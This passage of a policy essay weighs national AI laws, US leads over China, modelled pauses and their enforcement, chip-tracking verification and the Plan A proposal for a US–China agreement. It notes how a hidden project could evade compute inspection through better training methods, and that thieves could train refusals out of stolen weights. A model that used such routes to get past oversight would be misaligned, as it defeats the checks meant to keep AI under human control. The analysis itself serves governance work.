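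The laws do almost nothing to equalise the time-to-deployment tax. A developer must publish certain documents by the day of release, but Illinois accepts the system cards that leading companies already produce. None of the four laws imposes a waiting period or limits how fast a company may advance. The Commission could delay a particular model by keeping it off the European market, which is the closest any regulator comes to making a company take more time.

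Developers are also mostly free to choose their performance tax. No state decides how many dangerous requests a model must refuse, whether classifiers must check its answers, or whether its reasoning must stay readable. The EU's requirement that developers reduce systemic risk could eventually cover all three, and the Commission's questions about monitorability suggest it is interested in readable reasoning. Until the Commission sets a standard, a developer can comply with the American laws by writing an undemanding framework, following it exactly and releasing its model weeks before a more careful rival.

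## Extending the rule across countries

A national law can make every developer in the country accept the alignment tax, but it doesn't bind developers abroad. If the law delays domestic developers by more than their lead over foreign developers, a foreign developer that skipped the safety work builds the system first, and the law has only changed which country the unaligned system comes from.

### What a nine-month lead allows

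Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of everyone abroad, and a U.S. law delays all the American developers equally. If the safety work takes six months, the United States can require it alone and its developers will still finish three months ahead. If the work takes eighteen months, a foreign rival will finish nine months before they do. To stay ahead in that case, the United States needs a longer lead or a rival that slows down too.

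Amodei is asking for something close to the second case. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He puts the US lead over China at six to 12 months, so the United States could take at most one extra year on its own.

Simple subtraction may be too pessimistic. A follower makes part of its progress by copying the leader, and it has less to copy once the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much this helps. Let u be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader halts. If the two were advancing at the same speed until then,

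catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

When the follower copies almost nothing, u is close to zero and the ratio is 1, so the leader can halt only for as long as its lead. When copying accounts for four-fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2. A leader nine months ahead could then halt for about eighteen months, but that would use up its whole lead. The formula ignores growth in the follower's computing power, which would shorten the possible halt.

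Nobody has measured the four-fifths figure. Gan calculated it as the amount of copying implied by a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, both of which are judgments by the AI Futures Project. A government that used the figure to plan an eighteen-month halt would be relying on someone's estimate of how long it could halt.

Theft shortens the usable lead. Suppose spies copy the weights of an American model three months after its developer finished it. The thief is now three months behind that model instead of nine, and can train away its refusals. The six-month delay is now longer than the lead. The thief may still be slow to build the next model, because it did not get the chips and staff that made this one.

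Publishing a model's weights has a similar effect. If a company anywhere releases a model as good as the best ones were four months ago, developers in every country can start from that level. A country that delays new models by law but ignores how well companies guard them could be relying on a lead it no longer has.

A foreign rival also changes which domestic rule works best. In Gan's model of three competing companies, the common rule nearly stopped capability research. With a foreign rival six months behind, the same rule lets the rival overtake after 13.6 months. If the leader moves at the slowest constant pace that keeps its lead, the chance of catastrophe worldwide is 72 percent, compared with 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader instead puts 5 percent of its computing power into capability research and 25 percent into safety, the chance falls to 41 percent.

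Some domestic rules can increase worldwide risk. Gan tests one that makes researchers use a model from some months earlier, much as Amodei's waiting period would. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 to 68 percent but raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 87 percent. It slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when the models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. These results rest on one set of assumptions, but they are a reason to combine a waiting period with something that also slows the follower.

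### Preserving the lead

A country can lengthen its lead by slowing a rival's research or by making its own work harder to copy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for keeping the United States ahead of China, mainly through control of chips. It calls computing power the most important ingredient in AI, and notes that American companies design the most capable chips and that the US government already limits China's supply.

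Gan compares simplified versions of both approaches. The last column assumes that the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing the lead.

| Change to the follower | Its catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Own research is a quarter slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Copying is half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

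None of these changes alone would turn a nine-month lead into a safe eighteen-month delay. Chip limits gain little time in this model because research speed rises only with the square root of computing power. Export controls would have to cut the follower's computing power by about 44 percent to slow its own research by a quarter, and the leader would gain a month and a half.

Halving the rate of copying gains almost three months. But Gan doesn't estimate what either policy would cost, and halving the flow of ideas may be harder than stopping chip shipments.

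In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described a Plan C, in which the United States slows down by a few months, no more than its lead over China, and a Plan B, in which it also slows China against China's will. A moderate version of Plan B would use very strict export controls, a harsher one would sabotage Chinese AI programmes through cyberattacks, and the harshest would use military strikes. Each step gains more time but makes war more likely, and Kokotajlo ranks a third world war among his main worries about superintelligence. Protecting a company's own secrets is much less provocative, so it should come first.

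The United States can preserve its lead and still seek an agreement. Amodei wants it to keep its export controls while seeking coordination with China on AI safety. IFP, an American think tank, recommends extending the US lead to gain time and proposes a programme to develop tools for checking compliance with an agreement. If the time gained is only a few months, it is best used to negotiate.

### An agreement that weakens with time

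When both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, neither gives up its position. Gan estimates that a joint pause of 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe worldwide to 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent from a pause by the leader alone. But a joint pause can last longer, and the estimated chance falls to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36 months.

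Those figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff safely, for example because it can then protect the others. If the second country then completes its own takeoff with weaker safety work, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 percent. An agreement therefore also has to cover what happens after the pause.

It also has to survive the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example, each country values a joint pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. With a chance q of discovery in time, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

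2.5 ≥ q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

which means a q of at least 32 percent. Inspectors don't have to catch nearly every violation to make cheating unattractive. But at exactly 32 percent, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government with a lot to lose would want better odds.

Finding a secret programme helps only if inspectors do so before the follower catches up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a programme that starts later can move faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Inspectors therefore have less time to find a later programme and must look harder, which costs more. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. In the example,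 this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify that both do the same safety research | 25.5 |
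| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't begin |

The dates aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence. Cheating also looks more rewarding here than in some of his other results. A follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first after its scheduled restart. The secret advance benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use.

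Gan finds a different problem when he replaces this example's mild risks with the much higher ones in his takeoff model. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only in the sixth month, after safety research has made a race more survivable. The agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

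The direction of the main result is easier to trust than the dates. An agreement that freezes training but lets chips accumulate becomes harder to enforce every month, even if neither side's models improve. Negotiators should also limit the growth of computing power, or decide in advance how to use the pause and when to restart training.

### What inspectors can and can't see

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that agreement between governments on limits may depend on whether they can check that the limits are being followed. Chips are the most promising thing to check. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to licensed data centres.

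Existing chips are harder to trace, but most are in data centres that match small cities in size and electricity use. Inspectors could use sales records to find many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the project's proposal. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the proposal, write that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

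Inspectors could also detect large training runs. Training needs faster connections between more chips than answering customers' questions does. Kokotajlo suggests limiting those connections in data centres that serve customers, which would make training there extremely inefficient. Inspectors could then concentrate on the sites built for training and leave customers' conversations as private as they are now.

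Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Alexander expects development to take one to two years, and IFP's recommendations include hardware testbeds and a first fully verifiable data centre. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments start tracking hardware and monitoring chips now, so that they can restrain AI later if they decide to. It doesn't count these steps as a halt.

The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss may be tolerable for a while. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that a project with a tenth of the computing power goes about three times slower. One with 1.5 percent would go about 7.4 times slower, so a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed would last about 11 years. This is roughly in line with the AI Futures Project's own estimate of more than a decade.

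But inspectors can't detect a better training method, because it requires no new building or extra electricity. Suppose the hidden project discovers one that needs only a tenth as much computing power. Its chips would then do the work of 15 percent of the original stock, and the same rule of thumb would shorten the takeoff from 11 years to less than four.

Readers argued over this gap in the LessWrong comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. One wanted criminal penalties for researchers who spread advanced knowledge about AI. In reply, a reader estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so limiting chips would slow it too. In another reply, a reader warned that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe.

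If the 90 percent figure is roughly right, chip limits remain useful for many years, though one exceptional discovery could still defeat them. Inspectors inside research laboratories might notice such a discovery, but they would also learn how it works, and each government could then use it in secret.

### Plan A and joint development

Countries could avoid a race altogether by building advanced AI in one joint project, since there would be no rival to overtake. Plan A, the main recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, doesn't go that far. Companies would stay separate and each country would regulate its own, but the United States and China would inspect each other's data centres and share their research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the July release of *AI 2040* as a call to delay superintelligence to 2040.

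In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement. The two countries reach one in 2029 and move AI chips into monitored data centres. Companies keep training models up to a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. In 2035 they pause at about the level of the best human experts, use those systems to work on alignment, and restart in 2040. The ceiling would be a common rule for developers in both countries.

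Companies would publish everything that happens in the data centres where they do research and training. Kokotajlo expects this to expose violations, help scientists understand why models misbehave, and let companies in more countries reach the frontier. Sharing also weakens the motive to race, as it did in Gan's model of competing companies.

Sharing makes an agreement more attractive while it lasts, but it also brings the countries level, which makes it more dangerous if one side leaves. In Gan's example, a country that starts cheating from a tie is ahead immediately. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement between equals can hold. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, the agreement can hold for 12.4 months, compared with 18.9 when one country starts ahead.

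As a fail-safe, Plan A has the countries destroy the data centres they built under the deal if it collapses. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that 100 times as much computing power would make a renewed race about ten times faster, so he wants the world to return to roughly the computing power it had before the deal. Without the fail-safe, a five-year pause would be much longer than any agreement lasts in Gan's example. One participant in the LessWrong discussion would restrict the supply of chips from the start and thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Gan's results favour that version because growth in computing power weakens the agreement over time.

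Another reason Alexander gives not to plan for a very long pause is that arms-control agreements break down. Russia and the United States limited nuclear weapons for decades under START and New START, but tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. He says the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Kokotajlo may regret that almost nothing important happens in American law in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first. It may be easier to pass than a treaty, and a country that already inspects its own developers can offer others a working model. A legislature therefore needn't wait for a treaty before requiring any safety work that can be done without losing the lead.

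### Whether China would agree, and who would hold the power

The main objection to slowing down is that it would hand the lead to China. Amodei writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, and Anthropic warns that AI could soon enable repression on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power between countries. A delay would hand China the lead only if it lasted longer than the usable lead and China didn't slow down too.

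How hard China is trying to win is disputed. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across many industries and services, not to achieve AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It also warns that China may feel forced to race if the story becomes widely believed. This is a reason to try diplomacy early, but it doesn't make a long American delay safe, because Chinese companies could reach dangerous capabilities while pursuing ordinary commercial goals, and the government could change its mind.

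China may have its own reasons to sign. Alexander points out that it faces the same danger of losing control and the same social disruption, and that an enforced tie would suit the country that is behind. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is most likely to refuse the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that protected the American advantage as containment. Better inspections can't settle that disagreement. A narrower agreement, such as a shared limit on the largest training runs without shared algorithms, would require less of both countries but give China less reason to sign.

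Other critics fear how the rule would be enforced. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a reply to them, reports that several called chip tracking a "global panopticon". The charge is exaggerated for now, since inspectors would monitor large data centres, not private conversations. It could become fairer if, as Alexander expects, smaller and smaller computers are eventually able to train dangerous AI. He concedes that stopping this entirely might require measures that seem authoritarian.

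A more immediate worry is who sets the limits. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A mostly makes training visible and leaves the powerful to decide what to ban. Alexander himself describes countries other than the United States and China as observers with almost no vote. Kokotajlo answers that a race would concentrate power even more, because the leading companies are American and one government could take control of them. He is probably right, but an agreement would still need a fixed procedure for setting the limits, to keep the powerful from dominating the rest.

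### Where the talks stand

Existing diplomacy falls far short of any of these proposals. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps.

A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit training or give anyone the right to inspect anything. Some computer scientists want to go further. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI.

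As a modest next step, *The Closing Window* suggests that governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. Neither side would have to slow down, and each would learn whether the other is willing to disclose things it could hide. If the two countries later agreed on a limit, inspectors could start with the disclosed locations.
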